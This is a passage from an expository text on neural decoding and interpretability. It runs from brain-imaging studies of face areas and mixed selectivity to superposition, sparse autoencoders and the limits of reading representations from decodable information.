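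Spiridon and Kanwisher's result appeared in the same networks. For each set of 30 units, the table lists its score for its preferred category and its highest score for any other category.

| 30 units most selective for | Preferred category | Best other category |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 85.4% | 81.2% (bottles) |
| Houses | 81.8% | 82.9% (chairs) |
| Chairs | 76.5% | 84.9% (houses) |
| Bottles | 79.0% | 82.3% (faces) |
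| Scissors | 76.5% | 83.6% (bottles) |
| Shoes | 69.3% | 85.0% (bottles) |

Only the face units did best with their own category, although Cowell and Cottrell had built in nothing special for faces. This happened because photographs of faces closely resemble one another and look unlike anything else in the set, while scissors vary widely and share parts of the grid with shoes. Cowell and Cottrell measured this by grouping pictures according to the similarity of their activation patterns and finding the smallest group that held all eight sampled pictures of a category. Across the face units, faces made up 68% of that group on average, compared with 18% to 24% for the other categories.

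Other evidence points to the pictures. *Partially Distributed Representations of Objects and Faces in Ventral Temporal Cortex* trained the same kind of classifier once on brain maps and once on the pictures. The classifier trained on the pictures mostly confused the same categories as the one trained on brain maps.

Cowell and Cottrell stress that their simulations cannot rule out a face module, and that other data may support one. Their networks also differ from the brain in at least one obvious way, since they lack its surplus of voxels that prefer faces and houses. But the model undermines the inference even if it is a poor model of the brain, because it produces the supposed signature of a module without having one.

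The model also blurs the distinction that the two camps disagreed about. After training, faces strongly activated a corner of the grid that contributed little to other categories. An observer who knew only the activations could reasonably call that corner a face area, but it arose from the same learning rule as the rest of the grid. Patterns of activity can therefore show whether an area's responses are specialised, but not whether it has special machinery. Similarly, if a group of neurons in a language model responds mainly to computer code, the group may exist only because code looks so unlike other text.

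### Information that scans missed

Haxby's critics worried that decoders find too much, but decoders can also miss information. Researchers can measure how much they miss in monkeys by scanning the face patches and recording from neurons inside them. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) did both in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, using pictures of five men, each from five angles. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, four monkeys had electrodes and five were scanned, with one animal in both groups.

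In every patch, a decoder could tell the angle of the face from the scans, which agreed with the recordings. It could not tell which man the monkey was looking at, even though neurons in the patches nearer the front of the brain encoded identity very strongly. The most informative patch is AL, because its neurons encode both properties. The scanner, animals and cortex were the same for both, so a generally poor signal cannot explain why the decoder recovered angle but not identity.

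Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to where the neurons lie. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to sit together, while neurons that prefer the same man are scattered. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a voxel averages 100,000 neurons, each of which responds more strongly to one of two men by one unit. If preferences are scattered at random, they nearly cancel, and the typical difference left in the voxel is

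$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.003.$$

If the neurons instead form clusters of 10,000 with the same preference, the voxel contains only ten independent clusters, and the typical difference is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, a hundred times larger. Although the neurons carry the same information in both cases, the best weighted sum of 500 voxels, each with independent noise of one unit, would be right 51% of the time in the scattered case and almost always in the clustered one.

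Recordings from macaque face patches (Meyers, 2015) are consistent with this. All the information a decoder could extract lay in patterns across neurons, and the population's total activity held relatively little. A voxel's signal is much closer to total activity than to a pattern across neurons.

A decoder's failure on scans is therefore poor evidence that a region lacks information. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) had already studied human volunteers and could tell individual faces apart using scans of the anterior temporal cortex, but not of the fusiform face area. They still judged that both regions probably contain information about individual faces. Their success in the anterior region also means that the monkey result depends on how neurons are arranged in a particular piece of cortex, and is not a general limit on decoding identity from scans.

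The neurons in these experiments may have been responding to facial features rather than identity. With only five men, a neuron that responds to a certain hairline or pair of eyes would also distinguish them. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports that parts of the face do account for such responses. Even so, the neurons carried information about the pictures that the scans failed to reveal.

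Researchers who probe an artificial network can read each neuron separately, so they do not face this particular problem. In most layers, a neuron's position also has no meaning. The problem returns when researchers pool activations to save memory, as Alain and Bengio did with one of their networks. If a property raises some of the pooled values and lowers others, a probe may miss it, just as the scanner missed the men.

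### What the success of scanning implies

If scanners can barely detect scattered codes, the many successes of scanning should reveal something about how the brain codes information. Guest and Love (2017) argue in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* that the code must be smooth in two ways.

One is that neurons with similar preferences must cluster enough for voxels to differ from each other, as they do for face angle in the monkeys. The other, which they call functional smoothness, concerns meaning instead of location. Similar inputs must produce similar patterns. If inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ produce patterns $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

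$$\text{sim}(x_1, x_2) \propto \text{sim}(y_1, y_2).$$

A code can preserve all the information about an object without giving similar objects similar patterns. Guest and Love give the example of a factorial code. Take three features, A, B and C, each either 1 or −1, and let eight units hold a constant 1, the three features, the three products of two features and the product of all three. An object with features (1, 1, 1) produces eight 1s. Changing only the last feature, to give (1, 1, −1), produces four 1s and four −1s. The dot product of these two patterns is zero, so they are perpendicular, as is every other pair of different patterns. Under such a code, the pattern for a robin would be no closer to the pattern for a sparrow than to the pattern for a car. Cryptographic hash functions, which assign an arbitrary output to each input, also discard similarity. Since brain scans show that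 related objects produce related patterns, Guest and Love conclude that the brain cannot rely on such codes alone.

Success in decoding brain scans shows that the brain's code has a smooth part, as Guest and Love say, but not how large that part is, because scans would miss the rest. Issa and Papanastassiou (2013) tested this more directly by mapping the object preferences of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex and comparing the maps with scans. The neural maps had reproducible structure finer than a millimetre, but they predicted the scans only weakly before smoothing and quite well after it. So scanners pick up the smooth part of the code but miss finer structure.

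A decoder can succeed even if the code is not functionally smooth. If the brain gave each photograph its own arbitrary pattern, a decoder could pass a split-half test that used the same photographs in both halves, because each pattern would recur. It would fail with new photographs. The argument for smoothness therefore rests on results such as Spiridon and Kanwisher's test with different examples and Haxby's match between photographs and line drawings.

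Guest and Love also measured functional smoothness in artificial networks. In untrained networks with random weights, it fell from 0.86 after one layer to 0.22 after eight, partly because of the weights they chose. Each unit adds up 100 inputs with weights of typical size 1, which gives sums of around 10 in size, and the activation function then maps almost all of these to nearly 1 or −1. Similar inputs whose sums fall on different sides of zero therefore end up far apart. With smaller weights, similarity would probably last through more layers.

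Their result from a trained network does not have this weakness. They showed 40 photographs of animals, vehicles and musical instruments to the image recogniser Inception v3. In a middle layer, lions and robins produced more similar activity than lions and guitars did. In a late layer, different lions produced similar activity, but mopeds and sports cars produced no more similar activity than mopeds and robins did. Activity was also spread over more units in the late layer, so a code can become more distributed and less smooth at the same time. A scan of a brain area that worked like the late layer would reveal few relations between categories, even though the area contained plenty of information about each.

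### Neurons that respond to combinations

The products in the factorial code have a counterpart in real neurons. A neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to several properties at once. The mixing is linear if the neuron adds separate contributions from each property. It is nonlinear if the response to one property depends on another, as when a neuron fires for a certain object only during a certain task.

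Nonlinear mixing lets a later neuron compute functions that it otherwise could not. Suppose two properties $x$ and $y$ are each 1 or −1, and a neuron should fire only when they match. No weighted sum $w_1x + w_2y + b$ can do this, because the sums for the two matching cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2b$, and so do the sums for the two non-matching cases, so the sums can't be positive for both matching cases and negative for both non-matching ones. But if some neuron already responds to the product $xy$, a single weight on that neuron is enough.

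An influential 2013 analysis tested for this kind of mixing in 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that supports planning and memory. Two monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four and had to remember them in order. In some blocks of trials they then had to recognise the sequence, and in others recall it by looking at the objects in the right order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

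Many neurons responded to particular combinations of task and objects. One responded most to object C as the first object, and fired more for it in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to A or D as the second object, but only in the recall task and only after C. Decoders could read the task and both objects from the whole population with close to 100% accuracy. The researchers then added noise to each neuron's responses so that its average response was the same in both tasks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. No neuron was then selective for the task by the usual test, but a decoder could still identify the task from the population. It did better late in the trial, when the monkeys had more to remember.

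The researchers also tested how many different rules a linear decoder could apply to the activity. A rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of the 24 conditions, so there are $2^{24}$ rules, or about 16.8 million. The dimensionality of the activity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules that a decoder can learn. It reached its maximum of 24 after the researchers enlarged the population with artificial neurons, which they made by swapping the object labels in real recordings. Simulated neurons that each responded to one property gave fewer than eight dimensions, enough for fewer than 256 rules.

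In the recall task, which has 12 conditions, the dimensionality of the neural responses was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they made mistakes. Yet a decoder could identify both objects just as well on error trials. The drop in dimensionality came from the nonlinear part of the responses, since it disappeared when the researchers removed that part. This suggests that the format of the information about the objects matters for behaviour. The evidence is correlational, though, and a lapse of attention, for example, might have disrupted both the nonlinear mixing and the answer.

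Later recordings make mixing look less dominant. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas, though more in the prefrontal one. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers. Some of their prefrontal neurons responded only to a number or only to the decision, and others to combinations. The activity representing the decision occupied few dimensions and had the same form whatever the numbers, so a decoder could generalise to new pairs.

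One would expect this trade-off from the factorial code. Products of properties make more rules available to a decoder, but they also push related situations apart, so what the decoder learns about one situation helps less with the next. Prefrontal cortex seems to use codes both with and without such products. Scans are least suited to the kind of code for which the prefrontal recordings are best known, because that code doesn't give similar meanings similar patterns and, as far as anyone has found, isn't neatly arranged in space.

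Mixed selectivity differs from superposition, although both make single neurons hard to interpret. Superposition arises when a network represents more features than it has neurons, whereas the 24 dimensions in the monkey experiment fit easily into 237 neurons.

A neuron that responds to several things may be responding to one feature they share. Cao (2025) examines human neurons that respond to the faces of several people, and compares their responses with a map of facial features taken from an artificial network trained to recognise faces. The map uses no brain data, so researchers can use it to judge independently whether the people who excite a neuron look alike. If they do, the neuron's responses are mixed when the faces are grouped by name, but not when they are grouped by appearance. The same ambiguity affects artificial neurons, because whether a neuron's inputs count as unrelated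 depends on which properties the researcher starts with.

### Does the brain read the whole pattern?

Neither scans nor recordings have shown whether later areas of the brain use all this spread-out information. Haxby and colleagues found information about several categories throughout the ventral temporal cortex. They acknowledged that this made it puzzling that some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise most objects. If every part of the cortex contributed equally to every category, damage should not be so selective. They replied that such injuries tend to be large, and that nobody had shown that the critical damage lay in the small region that responds most to faces. This was a fair reply in 2001, but it isn't evidence that the brain uses weak responses.

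Information can also be present in an area because another area sent it there. *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data* discusses experiments in which people looked at a blank screen and recalled pictures they had learned. Activity in their primary visual cortex reflected the location and structure of the remembered pictures, although their eyes were supplying no information about them. Someone could correctly decode a picture from that area and still be wrong to conclude that the area was its source. Similarly, if a category can be decoded from ten areas, all ten may work on it, or one may do so and the others receive the result.

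Much current research examines how signals combine within a brain area rather than whether a category is present. For example, Hosseini and Soto (2026) point out that a region may respond mainly to the shape of a face while the face's movement still alters its response. They use decoders to look for this influence of movement, which is commonly thought to be processed in a separate pathway from shape.

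Work since 2001 has made it hard to defend the idea that a brain region carries information only about the category it responds to most strongly. But the scans can't distinguish neurons that each respond to many things from a mixture of specialized neurons, and even a complete recording of every neuron wouldn't show which responses the next area uses. In artificial networks, researchers can record every unit, so they can examine what each one responds to without inferring it from averages. Single units often respond to a puzzling assortment of things, and one explanation is that the network has more features to represent than it has units.

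## Superposition in neural networks

Suppose a layer has $m$ neurons and the network represents $n$ features in it, with $n$ larger than $m$. If each feature has its own direction in activation space, the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$y = Az = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_na_n.$$

Here $y$ lists the activity of the $m$ neurons, and $z$ lists the strengths of the $n$ features, most of which are zero for any one input. Each column $a_i$ of the table $A$ is the direction of one feature. When there are more features than neurons, some of these directions must overlap.

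Overlap alone would be a weak criterion, because a network could cram a million directions into two dimensions and lose track of all of them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore add a second condition: a single decoder must be able to recover the strength of every feature to within a chosen error. They score recovery by

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i-\hat z_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i)},$$

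where $\hat z_i$ is the decoder's estimate. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. The definition leaves open what kind of decoder to use, and much of the dispute over reading superposed features comes down to that choice.

The equation also assumes that features add. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on an image recogniser. They added its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembled its activation vector for a picture of both. The result held for ten further examples, but not for the raw pixels. Some properties don't fit the equation. For example, language models appear to represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one direction.

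### Distributed codes without superposition

A distributed code need not involve superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) borrows an example from neuroscience with sixteen items, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours. A purely local code would use sixteen neurons, one for red triangles, one for red squares and so on. Four shape neurons and four colour neurons could represent the same items with eight, and each neuron would help represent four items. Four on-off neurons would also be enough, because they have $2^4 = 16$ patterns. People call both of the smaller codes distributed, but only the four-neuron code has fewer neurons than the eight features (four shapes and four colours).

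We can rotate the eight-neuron code so that every neuron responds to every shape and every colour. The code is then fully distributed, but its eight feature directions are still perpendicular, so a weighted sum can still read each feature perfectly. There is no superposition, because the code has only eight features for its eight neurons.

For the same reason, mixed selectivity is not evidence of superposition. Nonlinear mixing, as in the monkey recordings, is roughly the opposite of superposition because it spreads a few variables over many dimensions. Artificial neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. According to Shi and colleagues, random starting weights may assign two features to the same neuron, and training may never separate them, even when the network has spare neurons.

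### Five features in two dimensions

A small example has five features and two neurons. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. A linear readout for a feature multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results. The table shows the five readouts when only feature 1 is active and when features 1 and 3 are both active, each at strength 1.

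| Feature | Angle | Reading, feature 1 active | Reading, features 1 and 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With only feature 1 active, its own readout gives 1 and its two neighbours each give 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. Researchers call these unwanted readings interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. A ReLU, one of the most common nonlinear functions in artificial networks, sets negative values to zero, so a single layer can remove this interference.

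The cleaning fails when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies midway between them. The readout for feature 2 is therefore 0.62 although feature 2 is absent, while the readouts for features 1 and 3 are only 0.19 each. Because a single active feature leaks 0.31 to its neighbour, any threshold high enough to remove that leak also removes both features that are present.

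If features can vary in strength, no decoder can fix this, because feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same activity. If features are only ever on or off, feature 2 alone gives a vector of length 1 instead of 0.62, and a nonlinear decoder can tell the two cases apart. All 16 on/off patterns with at most two active features produce different activity. Whether a feature can be recovered therefore depends on the values features can take as well as on their directions.

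Sharing dimensions also does less harm when features are sparse, because they are rarely active together. If five features are each independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active on half of inputs, that share is more than 80%.

Sparsity does not help a purely linear readout in the same way. For independent features with equal variance, the best linear readout explains on average $m/n$ of the variance, here 40%, however rare the features are. The readout with a threshold explains about 97% when each on-off feature is active on 1% of inputs. A poor linear estimate of a feature's strength is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent. Yes-or-no probes are less affected because they already apply a threshold to their weighted sum. They fail when certain features are active together, such as features 1 and 3.

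### How many neurons recovery takes

Suppose two different feature lists, $z$ and $z'$, produce the same activity, and each has at most $k$ active features. Then $A(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. Recovery is therefore unique if no set of $2k$ or fewer directions can cancel out in a weighted sum. In two dimensions, any three directions can cancel, so the pentagon guarantees unique recovery for one active feature but not for two. More generally, any $m + 1$ directions in $m$ dimensions can cancel, so this guarantee requires at least two neurons per active feature.

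If strengths cannot be negative, sparse features can sometimes be recovered from fewer dimensions than would otherwise be needed. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) represent red, green and blue by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, has the same point as a salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If each colour may use at most two of the three components, the salmon is excluded and every remaining colour has its own point.

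Uniqueness does not tell anyone how to find the right features among a million candidates. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, provides practical methods. Its central result is that recovery is possible when the number of neurons is of order

$$m \sim k\,\ln(n/k).$$

The number of measurements needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. One intuition is that specifying which $k$ of $n$ features are active takes roughly $k\log_2(n/k)$ bits, and the number of measurements grows in the same way. The result also requires $A$ to roughly preserve the length of every sparse feature vector, so that different vectors stay distinguishable. Random directions meet this condition with high probability.

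*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) considers a case with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. The formula gives about 920 neurons, while a single linear map would need about 20,000 to recover every such combination. A typical language model layer has 4,096, which falls between the two. Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors, but the gap is large enough to matter. A network can represent features linearly ($y = Az$) even when a linear decoder can't read all of them.

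The smaller figure assumes a decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for every activation vector, which a layer of a network cannot do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore study what a layer can do in one step, by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\top}y + b)$ for on-off features. They prove that, for well-spread directions, this identifies the active features in every case if there are at most on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of them. For random combinations, it succeeds with high probability up to order $m/\ln n$. With $m = 4{,}096$ neurons and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, again ignoring constant factors, the limit is 64 active features in the worst case and about 300 for random combinations.

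Elhage and colleagues point out that the logarithm allows fewer features than it seems to. If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features also raises the average number active at once, and the formula becomes $m \sim n\,p\ln(1/p)$. Ignoring constants, a layer could then hold about 22 features per neuron if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1%.

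### When training produces superposition

These results show that superposition can work, but not that training leads to it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with toy models small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists of features, each of which was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network compressed each list into fewer neurons and then tried to restore it:

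$$\hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^{\top}Az + b).$$

Training adjusted $A$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, with more important features counting for more.

With five features and two neurons, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When all features were active all the time, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had neurons.

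Suppose a network has one neuron to represent two on-off features, each independently active with probability $p$. If it stores only one feature, it makes an error whenever the other is active, so the expected error is $p$. If it instead stores both in opposite directions, so that $y = z_1 - z_2$, the ReLU can recover one feature from positive activity and the other from negative activity. Errors then occur only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. Both features are wrong in that case, so the expected error is $2p^2$. Storing both gives a lower expected error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at 1% the error is fifty times lower.

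The features switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. As one feature in a pentagon became rarer, the shape first stretched, then collapsed into two opposite pairs once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Features that tended to occur together usually ended up perpendicular, while features that never occurred together ended up opposite. Training can therefore arrange the directions so that the most damaging combinations are rare, which matters for anyone relying on the pentagon example.

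Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the shapes would. The evidence from trained language models is still indirect, because nobody has a list of the models' features. In one experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, the summed activations of three neurons identified one compound word almost perfectly, although neurons of this kind also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would explain this, but the experiment did not test whether the layer held more features than neurons.

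### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a researcher knew $A$, recovering the features would be a compressed sensing problem, but in a trained network both $A$ and $z$ are unknown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both from unlabeled activations alone, assuming that each input involves only a few features.

The researcher first runs a large amount of text through the network and records the activation vectors at one layer. The SAE then turns each vector $y$ into a much longer list of numbers called latents. Latent $i$ has the value

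$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot y + b_i),$$

which is a linear readout with a threshold, like the one that cleaned up the pentagon. Next, the SAE rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one learned direction $d_i$ for each active latent:

$$\hat y = c + \sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Researchers call the set of learned directions a dictionary. Training changes the weights, thresholds and directions to make the following quantity small:

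$$\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero. It includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long. After training, the researcher looks at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and names the latent based on them, for example "French text". Researchers hope that each $d_i$ matches one column of $A$ and that each $f_i$ matches the strength of the corresponding feature.

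For the pentagon, an SAE could have one latent for each of the five true feature directions, each with a threshold of 0.31. Feature 1 alone would activate only latent 1, at 0.69, and a suitably scaled decoder direction would restore the original vector. If features 1 and 3 were both active, only latent 2 would activate. The sparsity penalty makes this worse, because the correct explanation requires 2 units of activity and the wrong one requires 0.62. Even with a perfect dictionary, choosing the sparsest explanation would identify the wrong feature here.

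The penalty also makes strengths too small, because it is lower for weaker latents. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the strongest latents and setting the rest to zero. The penalty can also cause absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for words beginning with L might not activate on "lion" because a lion latent is already active, and the penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. On Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size cut a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but it also lowered explained variance by two percentage points.

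### Millions of directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early SAEs worked on very small language models, but it was unclear whether the method would scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a medium-sized commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents.

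On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to brain science, errors in code or sarcasm, and many responded to the same idea in several languages. The SAE found these categories without being given them in advance, which a probe cannot do.

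The number of latents does not equal the number of features in Sonnet. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. One feature can also be split across several latents. Templeton and colleagues considered their collection incomplete and said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

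Explained variance is a poor substitute for such a check, because an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the true features. Shi and colleagues describe a simulation with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, in which two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, close to the minimum for Sonnet. Yet only three of the true directions had a close match in the learned dictionary. When some features occurred much more often than others, as in language, 7% to 9% had a match, and almost all of these were among the most frequent features. The simulated directions were random, and real features may be easier to find.

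### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Researchers can judge SAEs without knowing the true features by testing whether they help with a practical task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses probing as that task. Like a later layer of a network, an SAE cannot add information, but it could make the information easier to read, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable.

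Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of Gemma-2-2B. For each task, the SAE probe used the latents whose average activity differed most between the two answers. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they selected the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes included and once without, and compared the two choices on fresh test data.

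With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Including them also gave no average gain when there were as few as two training examples, or in separate tests where one answer was much rarer than the other. When up to half of the labels were flipped at random, a direct comparison showed no benefit from SAE probes over ordinary logistic regression.

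The SAE probes also generalised less well than logistic regression. They often did worse on eight tasks whose test examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance by being in another language or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. This was partly because some probes used irrelevant latents. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score on this task and one other.

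SAEs also did worse than simpler methods in other comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Shi and colleagues report a test on a network trained on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known. The best SAE scored 0.48 on whether individual latents identify properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. A 2025 comparison found SAEs uncompetitive both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. Some measures of SAE quality also barely distinguish trained dictionaries from ones with largely random directions, so control comparisons are needed.

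Barin-Pacela and colleagues accept these results but argue that SAEs fail because they learn poor dictionaries, not because sparse coding is the wrong approach. They generated data with known features and withheld certain combinations from training. For example, features 1 and 2 might occur together in training, and so might 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 would occur together only in the test data. In the pentagon, this combination would mislead a probe for feature 1.

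An algorithm that searched for the best sparse explanation of each activation vector was about 97% accurate on the new combinations when given the true dictionary, even with 10,000 features. When it had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 10,000 features, it learned a poor dictionary and was less accurate than the probe. Giving the algorithm an SAE's dictionary hardly improved on the SAE, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor performance to its dictionary. More data didn't fix the SAEs, although in a small test with 100 features it made the dictionary learned by the search algorithm almost perfect.

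They also tested the methods on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, using eight text classification tasks. Sparse coding with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. Sparse coding clearly improved on the SAE, but its lead of 0.2 percentage points over the linear probe is too small to be strong evidence that it works better. The tasks also didn't withhold combinations, so the main advantage of sparse coding has appeared only in artificial data so far.

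A further difficulty for this defence is that the network itself may be unable to use a feature that only a search can recover. The next layer computes weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions; it does not search for the best sparse explanation. Some SAE designers keep the encoder simple for this reason, though Shi and colleagues note that these designers did not test the argument experimentally.

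A better defence is that prediction is the wrong test. Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out benefits on other tasks, and learned directions do seem easier for people to understand. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 481 people sets of pictures that strongly activated either a neuron or a learned direction in one of two image recognisers, then asked them which of two new pictures belonged with the set. People did better with learned directions, especially in deeper layers. The directions came from a method that breaks activations into non-negative parts, not from an SAE, so the result supports learned dictionaries in general more than SAEs.

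Neuroscientists had seen the same split between understanding and prediction by 2012. According to Klindt and colleagues, sparse word vectors predicted brain scans about as well as ordinary ones but raised precision on a test of human interpretability from 46% to 92%. Current evidence similarly favours using a plain probe when a researcher already knows what to look for and has labels, and an SAE to suggest what might be there. The SAE's suggestions then need testing.

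### Mixing by the scanner and mixing by the network

Voxels and superposed neurons both give readings in which many things are mixed, but the mixing has different causes. A scanner records

$$v = Py = PAz,$$

where $y$ is the activity of the neurons and $P$ is a table that averages them into voxels. (Real scans also add delay and noise.) The averaging in $P$ belongs to the instrument. The brain doesn't read its own voxels, and a better instrument would remove the mixing. The mixing in $A$ belongs to the system, and would remain even if someone recorded every neuron perfectly. Brains may well have both.

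In an artificial network, a researcher can read $y$ directly, so $P$ is not needed. This removes the scanner's blur and noise, as well as the cancelling between neurons that hid the men's identities in scans of the monkey face patches. The researcher can also run millions of inputs instead of a few hundred trials.

Measuring $y$ perfectly does not reveal $A$, $z$ or even the number of features. A probe's best direction still depends on which other features vary in the data, and the probe can fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. Some of these failures also affect the network itself. The next layer receives the same activity the researcher measures, so if two combinations of features produce identical activity, neither can distinguish them. Elhage and colleagues found a related problem in their toy models, whose vulnerability to small, deliberately misleading changes in the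 input more than tripled as superposition formed.

Superposition is in one respect harder to study than the mixing in a voxel. Neuroscientists can check what a voxel contains by recording its neurons with electrodes, as they did in the face patches. Researchers cannot record a trained network's features separately from its neurons, so they have to infer the features. Outside toy models and simulations, they have no complete list of features to check the result against.

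## Why decodable information may not be represented

A decoder that beats chance shows that the recorded neural activity carries information about some property. Researchers often take this as strong evidence that the activity represents that property, an inference Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum. They argue that the dictum is false, and much of their case also applies to artificial networks.

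A representation, roughly as neuroscientists use the word, is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but they aren't a representation because nothing in the tree responds to them on account of that information. The metal strip in an old thermostat is a representation, because its bend varies with the temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Decoding tests whether a state carries information, but not whether the state plays a role in the system because of it.

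### The argument for the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that would bridge this gap, starting from two claims that few people dispute. First, if a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity contains information about them. Second, if one part of the brain stores information for another part to read, some procedure must be able to read it. But the second claim goes from representation to decodability, and the dictum goes from decodability to representation, so the argument needs another premise.

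Later visual areas can't add to the information that leaves the eye, just as later layers of a network can't add to the information in its input. Their job must therefore be to rearrange the information into a form that other neurons can use. Many neuroscientists call information "explicit" when a weighted sum of neurons' activity is enough to recover it. To a first approximation, a neuron also adds up weighted inputs, and it fires if the total is high enough, so a linear decoder can stand in for a neuron further along. If the decoder can extract some information, such a neuron could too, which makes the information available to the brain. On this argument, the activity therefore represents that information.

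Many researchers distrust nonlinear decoders for the same reason. A powerful one might perform computations that the brain never does. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are also "informationally greedy", meaning they use any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, whether or not the brain uses it.

The weak step is the one from "a neuron could extract it" to "the activity represents it". A training program chooses a decoder's weights with the help of the correct labels, whereas a real neuron has whatever weights it has. Take the earlier example of two voxels that average (3, 1) for faces and (1, 3) for houses, and suppose that they are neurons. A decoder separates faces from houses by subtracting one from the other. Now suppose that the only neuron receiving their output gives each a weight of 1. Its input is 4 in both cases. In general, a later neuron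 with weights $u$ registers a difference $d$ between conditions only through

$$u\cdot d = u_1d_1 + u_2d_2 + \dots + u_Nd_N,$$

which here is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The information is present in a perfectly convenient format, and nothing responds to it. A defender could say that the brain might learn to use it one day, but then the state does not yet play the role that the definition requires.

Ritchie and colleagues cite papers and reviews by leading figures in the field to answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini, for example, defined decoding as reading out "representational content" from measured activity.

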